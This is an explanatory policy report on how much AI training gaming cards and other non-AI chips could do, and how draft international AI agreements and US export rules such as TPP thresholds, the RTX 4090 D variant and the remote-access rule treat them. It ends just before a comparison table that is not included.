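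Bitcoin miners have had to take another route, because their machines are useless for AI. They do have land, buildings and a large grid connection, which a new data centre may wait years to get. Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner, signed 12-year contracts to host CoreWeave's equipment, which Blockspace valued at $10.2 billion in March 2025. Core Scientific removes its mining machines and refits the buildings, and CoreWeave supplies the accelerators. In November 2025 another Bitcoin miner, IREN, agreed a $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing from IREN's site in Childress, Texas, using newly bought Nvidia processors.

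Such conversions take months or years of construction. Bitcoin machines can tolerate dust, heat and power cuts, and many sit in little more than sheds with large fans. AI accelerators need dependable power, fast data links and, increasingly, liquid cooling. Headlines about miners "switching to AI" usually refer to this kind of rebuilding, in which miners install entirely new processors.

Hive's processors could have trained AI models while they were still mining, so a register that exempted them because they were used for mining would have understated Canada's AI capacity. Core Scientific's Bitcoin machines could never train models, and the accelerators that replaced them would enter a register when they were bought. Inspectors who checked only chips would find nothing to count at a Bitcoin site until the accelerators arrived, although the grid connection and building work would have been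 visible well before then.

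## How much AI training could be done on chips left out of a declaration?

A few dozen gaming cards in one building could carry out a training run that the strictest draft agreement would monitor, and somewhat more than a thousand could carry out one it would ban. The same cards in separate homes could do far less, because home internet connections are slow.

### What makes a chip useful for training

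A chip's arithmetic speed sets an upper limit on how much training it can do in a given time. Its memory, memory bandwidth and links to other chips determine how close it gets to that limit. The memory has to hold the model's weights and the values used to adjust them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which these numbers reach the arithmetic units. Links carry results between chips when a job is too big for one chip.

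The table gives Nvidia's specifications for five processors. The RTX 5090 is a gaming card, the RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card for designers and engineers, and the H100, H200 and B200 are data-centre accelerators. Speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists most of the figures for the RTX 5090, RTX PRO 6000 and H200.

| Processor | Trillion FLOP per second | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to nearby chips | Power |
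|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 210 | 0.21 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s | 575 W |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 504 | 0.51 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s | 600 W |
| H100 | 989 | 1.0 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| H200 | 990 | 1.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| B200 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 1,000 W |

The gaming card's rated speed is partly a commercial decision. According to Luo and colleagues, Nvidia limits the RTX 5090 to half the speed its circuits could reach in this kind of arithmetic. The RTX PRO 6000 has the same chip design without that limit, so a register based on rated speed would count the RTX 5090 as 0.21 of an H100 and the RTX PRO 6000 as 0.51, though their silicon is nearly identical.

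Memory is a bigger obstacle for gaming cards. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 2 billion weights therefore needs about 32 GB, all the memory of an RTX 5090, before storing intermediate results. A model with 72 billion weights needs about 1,150 GB, which requires at least 15 H100s or 48 gaming cards with 24 GB each.

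Memory bandwidth is less of a problem. The RTX 5090 has about half the bandwidth of an H100 but only a fifth of its arithmetic speed, so the 5090's arithmetic units should spend less time waiting for data.

The chips differ most in how fast they can exchange data. H100s in the same server can exchange 900 GB per second, counting both directions, while gaming cards have to use the computer's ordinary expansion slots, which carry at most 128 GB per second. A typical home internet connection uploads about 60 megabits (0.0075 GB) per second. An H100 can send 450 GB per second to another in the same server, which is about 60,000 times faster.

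### How many gaming cards make an H100?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming cards have the same computing power as 33 H100s of the same generation. At that ratio, 49 cards exceed 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold for monitoring a set of chips in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

The ratio depends on the number format. Baker and colleagues count operations on 8-bit whole numbers, but training commonly uses a 16-bit format. In that format, the RTX 4090, the top gaming card of the H100's generation, has about a sixth of the H100's rated speed, so 100 cards equal 17 H100s, and at least 96 cards are needed to exceed the limit.

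Scher and colleagues try to compare number formats on one scale by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each input. This works for the H100, which scores almost the same at 8 bits as at 16. However, the RTX 5090 also supports 4-bit numbers, and it scores twice as high at 4 bits as at 16. It would therefore take about 38 of these cards to exceed the limit at 4 bits and 76 at 16 bits, so parties could dispute the threshold by a factor of two if the drafter doesn't specify the format.

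The draft also has a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the combined memory of 16 H100s. It takes 54 cards with 24 GB each to exceed this, 41 with 32 GB, or 14 RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards. A set of chips needs monitoring if it exceeds either limit, so a design studio with 14 of these workstation cards on its network would have to declare them, even though their combined arithmetic speed is only that of about 7 H100s.

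### From cards to training runs

The amount of training that a set of chips can do follows from a simple formula:

training FLOP = number of chips × speed of each × utilisation × time in seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful training work. Well-run data centres often reach 35 per cent or more. With 100 gaming cards equal to 33 H100s, each H100 capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 90 days of about 7.8 million seconds, the calculation is

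33 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 9 × 10²² FLOP.

Ten thousand cards would give 9 × 10²⁴. If slow links between cards cut utilisation to 10 per cent, the results would be 2.6 × 10²² and 2.6 × 10²⁴.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Four of the proposals would ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how many gaming cards would reach each limit in 90 days, using the ratio from Baker and colleagues. For comparison, it also includes gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025, and xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of that year.

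| Training FLOP | What it corresponds to | Cards at 35% | Cards at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring starts (Scher and colleagues) | 12 | 39 |
| 10²³ | Ban on further training of existing models (Scher and colleagues) | 110 | 390 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on new training (Scher and colleagues) | 1,100 | 3,900 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B | 5,600 | 19,500 |
| 10²⁵ | Ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues); licensing (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 11,000 | 39,000 |
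| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, approximately | 560,000 | 1.9 million |
| 10²⁷ | Ban (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 1.1 million | 3.9 million |

The case for counting gaming cards therefore depends heavily on the agreement's training limit. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a single warehouse of former mining cards could matter. At 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator would need over a million cards working together, so the agreement could ignore most collections of gaming hardware with little risk.

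Time matters as much as the number of cards. A violator willing to wait a year would need only about a quarter as many, or some 275 cards for 10²⁴ FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation. A household with one card is still no concern at any of these limits, because even at 35 per cent the card would need almost three years to reach 10²² FLOP and more than 270 years to reach 10²⁴.

An exemption for scientific computing could free much more computing power for AI training. By the same formula, the El Capitan supercomputer could do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, as much as 130,000 gaming cards could.

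### Gaming cards in one building

There is now good evidence that gaming cards connected by a proper network can train language models efficiently. Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used 24 RTX 5090s for about ten days and 96 for another seven. The run took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token. Multiplying the cards' measured speed by their running time gives almost the same figure. The best version of the model performed almost as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024.

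With 24 cards, each card sustained 238 trillion FLOP per second, about 73 per cent of its rated speed for the run's mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. With 96 cards, the speed per card fell by about a fifth, to 192 trillion, because the cards spent more of each step combining their results. The table above assumes only 116 trillion per card, at 35 per cent utilisation. At the lower measured speed, about 670 RTX 5090s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, compared with 1,100 in the table.

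That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic. A model with 2 billion weights needs to be split across only a few cards, and the cluster had a 400-gigabit network between its servers, thousands of times faster than a home connection. A larger model would need more cards and more traffic between them, and efficiency was already falling at 96 cards.

The first phase of the run also shows that, even with low limits, unmonitored chips could do enough training to be reportable. By 16-bit speed, 24 RTX 5090s equal only 5 H100s, and their combined memory is 768 GB, so they fall well below both of the limits that Scher and colleagues set for monitoring chips. Yet at the measured speed they would pass 10²² FLOP, the level at which the same draft requires states to report training, in about 20 days. Scher and colleagues accept this kind of gap. They estimate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about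 a week, although at 35 per cent utilisation it would take three weeks. They chose this level so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and they consider models trained with that much compute harmless so far.

Companies have a financial reason to use gaming cards. Luo and colleagues estimate that the computing for their best model cost less than $6,900, and calculate that an RTX 5090 does about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H200. The comparison favors the gaming card because it uses the group's own hardware and electricity costs, spread over five years, but a commercial rental price for the H200. Still, an agreement that counted accelerators but not gaming cards would give companies another reason to use gaming cards.

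Software can also reduce the need for memory on the card. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-235B on one server with eight RTX 4090s. The model's 235 billion weights take up about 470 GB in 16-bit form, and the cards have 192 GB in total, so the server's 800 GB of ordinary memory had to hold what did not fit. The researchers used a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

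Eight such cards count as fewer than 3 H100-equivalents and would take more than three years to reach the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. No practical chip count will cover small adjustments to models people can already download.

### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that train a model across several of their own sites and communities that pool computers over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is about the first kind and describes a 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen large sites. A register would include those sites anyway. Scattered gaming cards could contribute only to the second kind.

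In an ordinary training run, chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, over home connections. The model needed about 235,000 updates. Sending one full update at 60 megabits per second would take about 8 days, so the whole run would take some 5,000 years.

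Researchers avoid most of this traffic by letting each participant train a copy of the model alone for many steps and share only the accumulated changes. In tests of one such method, DiLoCo, participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Participants can also compress their changes by using fewer bits for each number or sending only the largest numbers.

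*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed run of this kind. The table compares it with two earlier runs over the internet and with Puro-2B, which was trained on a single cluster.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²² | Up to 96 RTX 5090s in one cluster |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 participants with 8 H100s each |
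| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants over the internet |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 17 participants on average, with at least 8 B200s each |

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B at some point, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. They trained for about 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the model, which were compressed more than 146-fold. The chips were computing for 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1. The finished model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the normal way on nearly twice as many tokens and released in 2023.

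The 94.5 per cent differs from the utilisation in the training formula, because a chip can be busy without reaching its rated speed. From the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues give, eight B200s together did roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, between a fifth and a quarter of their rated 16-bit speed. This suggests that assuming 10 per cent utilisation is too pessimistic for powerful machines with good internet connections.

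But Covenant-72B is weak evidence about gaming cards. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so every participant had enough hardware to need monitoring under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The run is better evidence against leaving out small data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already warned that sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each could jointly do a large training run. They argue that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres if a well-resourced government might try this.

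### Could scattered gaming cards catch up?

A graphics card in someone's home has too little memory for the method behind Covenant-72B, in which every participant holds a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per weight, a 24 GB card can hold a model with about 1.5 billion weights, however many other cards join. Splitting one model among many participants avoids this limit but requires more frequent communication. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research, which develops such methods, has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights, about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B, on a volunteer network.

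Adding participants also makes each of them less useful. In research that Epoch AI cites, going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If that trend continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. Ten thousand gaming cards at 10 per cent utilisation would then do as much training in 90 days as a data centre could with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a twentieth of what the same cards could do in one well-connected building at 35 per cent utilisation. The sixfold penalty is an extrapolation from small experiments, so the real figure could be quite different.

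An RTX 5090 also uses about four times as much power as an H100 for the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic. The 560,000 cards needed to match Grok 4 even at 35 per cent utilisation would draw more than 300 megawatts if they were RTX 5090s, and their owners would have to be willing to pay for the electricity.

Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve many models, suits scattered cards better. The model attempts a large number of problems, and a program scores its answers. Computers that only generate answers need updated weights from time to time, but do not have to send back changes to every weight. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines took part, and those generating answers did four times as much computing as those adjusting the weights. An agreement that counted only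 the chips adjusting the weights would have missed most of the computing in that project.

Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* concedes that internet connections carry 100 to 1,000 times less data than the links in a data centre, but argues that no fundamental technical barrier remains. Pluralis has a commercial interest in this being true, but Epoch AI broadly agrees about bandwidth and expects much larger training runs over the internet to be feasible. Epoch AI doubts, though, that their organisers could assemble enough chips.

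To estimate how many they could get, Epoch AI looks at earlier networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, a network could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly the scale of GPT-4, released in 2023, and twice the level at which Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training. The comparison is generous, because volunteers can simulate proteins separately, while participants in a training run must keep exchanging results. At the upper end, a network with as much funding as Bitcoin mining, about $30 billion, could buy enough accelerators for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Those would be new data-centre chips, which a register could count when they were sold.

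In December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest ordinary ones. Epoch AI estimated that internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. Internet training would catch up in five or six years if both trends continued, but Epoch AI concluded that this was unlikely before 2030. There has since been some reason for caution about assuming 20-fold growth, because Covenant-72B used only eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, which came out more than a year earlier.

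For now, then, gaming cards in warehouses are a greater concern for an agreement than those in homes. Baker and colleagues limit their verification proposals to activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on owners of consumer hardware. Two thousand H100s correspond to about 6,000 gaming cards, far more than any household or internet café has. A limit of 2,000 H100s would still allow training runs of up to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, five times the threshold above which Scher and colleagues propose banning training.

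Any fixed limit will also apply to smaller collections of cards as hardware improves. Nvidia's top gaming card gained about a quarter in 16-bit speed and a third in memory from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090. Baker and colleagues avoid defining large-scale computing in terms of today's chips for this reason. But if governments keep raising the limit to spare gamers, they also allow larger training runs, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to lower the safe limit.

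## How do current proposals and export rules treat chips not meant for AI?

None of the main proposals exempts a large group of AI-capable chips just because the owner uses them for something else. The strictest draft counts any large enough cluster that could run AI, while others leave out gaming cards by covering only very large operations or only data-centre accelerators. US export rules already give such distinctions legal force, and have based them partly on how a manufacturer markets a chip.

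### A draft agreement based on capacity

In their draft agreement of November 2025, Scher and colleagues define AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". The definition also lists graphics processors as a class, which suggests that it covers gaming cards, although these seem to fall outside the quoted words. It also allows for hardware not designed for AI that can be "effectively repurposed". Scher and colleagues leave a more precise definition to an annex they have not written.

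The draft's commentary acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the draft defines what it covers by capacity. A "covered chip cluster" is a set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in one place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job over a network. According to the commentary, any cluster above the limit that could train or run AI needs monitoring. The examples include every supercomputer, so even a machine used only for climate simulations would need monitoring.

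The agreement's text is narrower than the commentary because it counts only "AI chips". The owner of LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer built entirely from CPUs, could argue that its processors are not primarily for AI, and another government could reply that someone might repurpose them. The draft's technical body would interpret the definition, but the United States or China could veto its decision.

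The cluster limit supports the draft's ban on new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, because an owner who stayed under the limit could break the ban only very slowly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation.

The authors also chose the limit to spare private owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the 25-gigabit limit is well above home internet speeds. A few old games consoles would fall far below the limit. However, the authors think it might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which is only 24 RTX 4090 gaming cards on their scale.

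Each state would have 120 days to register its covered clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Entries would give the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before anyone moved the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller groups of chips might have to move into one, with their owners using them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. It might be onerous for an animation studio with 60 gaming cards if it had to send all its film files back and forth over a network.

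Chips used for non-AI purposes can still get lighter inspections. The technical body would adapt its checks to how likely a cluster is to run AI and how sensitive the site is. A military computer unrelated to AI could therefore have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. The authors acknowledge that other parties might see such differences as unfair.

### Chips below the limit or outside the definition

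Under the draft, AI chips in groups below the limit can stay where they are without monitoring. Their owners must not combine them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring or use them for banned training. States would make "reasonable efforts" to watch for sales of more than one H100-equivalent, a threshold that three RTX 4090s would just exceed. The draft rejects registering every such sale, partly on the expectation that few loose chips will remain once states have catalogued the large clusters.

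The draft counts broken chips in the monitored system as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission. This certification resembles the termination of nuclear safeguards, but the draft has no equivalent of exemption by use, so a large cluster used only for animation stays on the chip register.

Advanced chips that fall outside the AI definition face controls only when they leave the coalition. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, a category that includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Member states could trade these freely with each other but would need authorisation to sell them to anyone else.

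Gaming cards are hard to classify under this scheme. Scher and colleagues suggest that factory inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by features such as specialised matrix circuits and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in data-centre accelerators. Modern gaming cards have the matrix circuits but use a cheaper kind of memory. An inspector might therefore let them leave the factory as ordinary chips, even though 48 RTX 4090s in one room would exceed the cluster limit.

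In an online discussion, one of the drafters was open to including some of this hardware and expected the agreement to cover desktop processors that Nvidia markets for AI, because they often perform within a factor of three of data-centre models. The drafter thought that the best consumer cards were probably less than ten times slower than an H100 and that banning them would be tolerable, but that banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. The drafter held these opinions weakly and wanted the technical body to settle what counts as an AI chip.

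Better algorithms are a larger threat to the exemption for small owners. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about 0.6 of an H100, less than two RTX 4090s, to give the same protection after three years. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. They would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient or allows it outside monitored sites, which could include research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. The draft therefore protects gamers' privacy partly by limiting what researchers may study, and if those limits failed, the case for leaving gaming cards alone would weaken quickly.

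### Proposals with a higher limit or a narrower scope

Baker and colleagues set their limit at thousands of high-end chips, but suggest that a practical limit might be as high as hundreds of thousands. They set it high partly to spare owners of consumer hardware and partly because verification often relies on samples and estimates, which may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. They think this narrow scope might also guard against government overreach, but concede that dangerous uses of an advanced model may not always need many chips.

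They also count chips as one cluster only if a single entity controls them, though the chips can be in many places. Ten thousand gamers who own similar cards are not a cluster under this test. The test is harder to apply to a market such as the Render Network, where many people own the cards, a software system assigns the jobs and a customer decides what to compute. An agreement would have to specify whose control matters.

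In their earlier study of verification, Scher and Thiergart would exclude sites based on the number and type of chips they hold. They also warn about distributed training, so a per-site limit would need a second rule about connections between sites, like the 25-gigabit test in the later draft.

Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and CPUs and leave it to further research whether anyone could use these chips to violate an agreement. The exclusion makes their task easier because their case for tracking new chips depends on the small number of companies that make high-bandwidth memory and do the advanced packaging for AI accelerators. Gaming cards generally need neither, so that part of the argument does not apply to them. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that better hardware and training methods that need less communication will let more training run on consumer GPUs.

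Two proposals limit the speed of hardware as well as the size of training runs. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for hardware above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, roughly 100 H100s, and ban hardware above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's limits are ten times higher. At these levels, a gamer with several graphics cards would have nothing to declare, but the owner of a warehouse once used for cryptocurrency mining might.

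The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, recommends that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that, under this plan, factories, buyers and data centres that handle AI chips would register and accept inspections, while owners of existing phones and laptops would need no licence. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on such devices would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which even a government could not do in secret.

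Under this plan, the concern would be the total production of consumer hardware. If output were heading for about twice its current level, governments might introduce tradable quotas or require chips that cannot train AI. At present growth rates, this would not happen until the mid-2030s. A production ceiling would require nothing from individual owners, but it is based on an estimate for the largest models. That estimate is much less reassuring if the agreement bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which about a thousand gaming cards in one building could reach in three months.

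Astral Codex Ten offers price as a rough guide to whether a reader owns an AI chip, since an H100 costs about $40,000 and a cheaper device does not contain one. This works for phones and laptops but would be a poor legal test, because an RTX PRO 6000 workstation card has about half the H100's 16-bit speed and sells for much less than half the price.

### How US export rules score a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence partly by a score called total processing performance, or TPP. Scher and colleagues use the same scale for their cluster limit. The formula is

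TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each input.

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and a chip's TPP is the highest result across number formats. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. An RTX 4090 can do about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 5,285.

The first controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange 600 GB per second or more with other chips. The controls did not cover gaming cards because their links are slow. Nvidia also made versions of its data-centre accelerators with slower links, the A800 and H800, for China. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and began to distinguish between chips by their market.

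Under the 2023 rule, the main control on AI chips covers a chip "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" only if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. For data-centre chips, the control can start at 1,600, depending on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. BIS added the density test so that a company could not replace one large controlled chip with several small uncontrolled ones.

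The table shows how the rule classified five Nvidia products.

| Product | Marketed for | TPP | Covered by the 2023 control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centres | 15,824 | Yes |
| L4 | Data centres | 1,936 | Yes, because of its density |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Games | about 2,570 | No |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 5,285 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 D | Games | about 4,710 | No |

The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, use the same chip design, and the RTX 4070 Ti has the higher score. The rule covered only the L4 because Nvidia sold it for data centres. This makes some sense because the L4 is a slim, low-power card that fits easily into a server. But these features belong to the card around the chip, which a workshop can change, as Chinese firms did when they rebuilt RTX 4090s for AI servers.

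*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes consumer GPUs as potential substitutes for controlled data-centre chips. It notes that consumer GPUs remain largely exempt from the controls, even though some are suitable for work that needs a lot of computing.

### The RTX 4090 and its Chinese version

BIS applied somewhat looser rules to the RTX 4090 than to the H100. An exporter could send gaming chips with a total processing performance above 4,800 to China under a licence exception if it notified BIS 25 days in advance and BIS did not then require a licence. In October 2023, the US government brought the new controls into force early for several Nvidia accelerators but not for the RTX 4090, because the order covered only data-centre products.

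Nvidia nevertheless designed a version that needed neither a licence nor a notification. The RTX 4090 D, launched in China at the end of 2023, had the same 24 GB of memory but about 11 per cent fewer arithmetic units, which brought its score just below 4,800. The RTX 5090 D followed in early 2025 with a score of about 4,750, compared with 6,700 for the standard RTX 5090.

A sharp limit on performance encourages this kind of adjustment. Gamers lost little, and someone assembling a cluster needed nine RTX 4090 Ds to match eight RTX 4090s. The limit had more effect over time, because China's best gaming card hardly improved by this measure when the next generation arrived.

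A fixed limit also covers more consumer chips as chips improve. Nvidia's second-best gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5080, scores about 3,600. The top card's score rose by about 27 per cent between generations. At that rate, the second-best card would pass the 4,800 limit in two more generations.

TPP does not measure memory, which can matter more than arithmetic speed when running a trained model. Nvidia's H20, a data-centre chip made for China, had a TPP of 2,368, below the 2023 limits. But it had 96 GB of very fast memory, and in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. The RTX 4090 D had twice the H20's TPP but remained outside this licence requirement.

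BIS still distinguishes data-centre chips from others, but it has reversed the burden of proof in one respect. Since 2025, a factory that makes an advanced chip for a designer BIS has not approved must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. One way to overcome the presumption has been to show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The processor in Microsoft's Xbox Series X console has about 15 billion and the one in the RTX 4090 about 76 billion, so such a test could separate consoles from the fastest gaming cards without anyone having to establish what either is for. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the latest changes, BIS has now narrowed the ways factories can overcome the presumption.

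### Allowances for small orders

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the caps to a belief that more computing power and data would probably bring major advances in AI within a decade. The administration wanted to control that power while still promoting American exports. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes three tiers of countries, the first with almost unrestricted access to the chips.

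The rule allowed small orders without a licence. A buyer outside the countries under a US arms embargo could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The government expected most orders to qualify, especially those from universities and medical institutions. It did not ask these buyers to prove that their work was harmless, because it judged the quantity too small to matter.

Chips bought under the allowance would not have counted towards the country's cap, which was about 50,000 H100s over three years for most middle-tier countries. Thirty buyers each using their full allowance could have imported 51,000 H100s in one year without using any of the cap. The one-tonne floor for unrefined uranium has the same weakness. Exemption by quantity avoids it because the whole country shares one allowance.

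BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Officials returned to the idea in early 2026 with a draft that tied licensing to the computing power a buyer planned to install. According to Tom's Hardware, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would have formed a separate tier, but the draft disappeared from the government's regulatory tracker at an early stage. Fudan University interprets the tier as a limited exemption for smaller businesses. If each GB300 counts as roughly one B200, 1,000 of them would equal about 2,300 H100s in 16-bit speed, somewhat more than the 2025 allowance.

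### What counts as significant computing power?

Export rules traditionally covered the movement of chips, not their use from abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover cloud computing. A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not legally import by renting them in another country. BIS (2026) announced a new rule in November 2026, saying it wanted to prevent companies from using such rentals to get around existing restrictions.

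The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 758 H100s or 2,270 RTX 4090s. At 35 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s could do about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 90 days. Scher and colleagues would ban training above half that amount.

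Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Two unlinked sites that each gave a Chinese customer 700 H100s would apparently stay below it, though together they would provide almost twice the threshold. The firm suggests that operators consider whether to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and sees how sites are added up as a key issue for industry to raise with BIS.

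The rule applies to chips already on the control list, so it keeps the distinction between gaming and data-centre products. A company that rented out 10,000 RTX 4090 Ds would provide about 47 million TPP, nearly four times the threshold. But the 2023 control left those cards off the list, and the rule does not appear to require a licence for them, even in a data centre with a Chinese customer.

### Promises about use

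In January 2026, BIS created a way to sell certain more powerful accelerators, including Nvidia's H200, to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an exporter has to vouch that nobody will use them for weapons, intelligence or other military work. It must also certify that the buyer will check its own customers and has a plan to physically protect the chips.

These buyers generally want the chips for AI, so the policy has to separate permitted AI work from forbidden AI work, an even finer distinction than the one between AI and rendering. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that BIS has almost no way to enforce the buyer's security plan once the chips have left the United States. It also predicts that exporters, who want the sale, will certify claims about market conditions that BIS will struggle to check. A declaration of non-AI use under an international agreement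 would face the same problem unless inspectors could verify it.

Nvidia has tried to regulate how its chips are used through a private contract. In late 2017, it added a clause to the driver software licence for its GeForce and Titan cards that barred customers from using the software in data centres, except for blockchain processing such as cryptocurrency mining. A gaming card needs its driver to work properly, so the clause in effect restricted where customers could use the hardware.

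Nvidia said that it had not designed the cards for demanding, round-the-clock work in data centres, and that it did not intend to stop researchers from using them on a smaller scale. The exception for miners seems inconsistent with this explanation, because mining also runs cards day and night in crowded buildings. Nvidia also had a commercial reason for the distinction, since AI companies that could not use gaming cards might buy its much more expensive accelerators, while miners had little reason to.

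The clause did not define a data centre, and Nvidia had no inspectors to check where its cards were used. Nvidia could threaten to sue a large, visible cloud company or stop supplying it, but had little power over a small workshop that bought its cards second-hand. The exception would also be a poor model for an AI agreement, because a mining warehouse is one of the few places where thousands of gaming cards are already in one place.

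### One rendering farm under different rules

Suppose an animation company has 1,000 RTX 4090s in one building and uses them only for films. They have a combined TPP of about 5.3 million, the same as 334 H100s. At 35 per cent utilisation, they could do about 9 × 10²³ FLOP of training in 90 days. The table lists the quantity limits in several of the rules and how much training H100s at each limit could do in 90 days.

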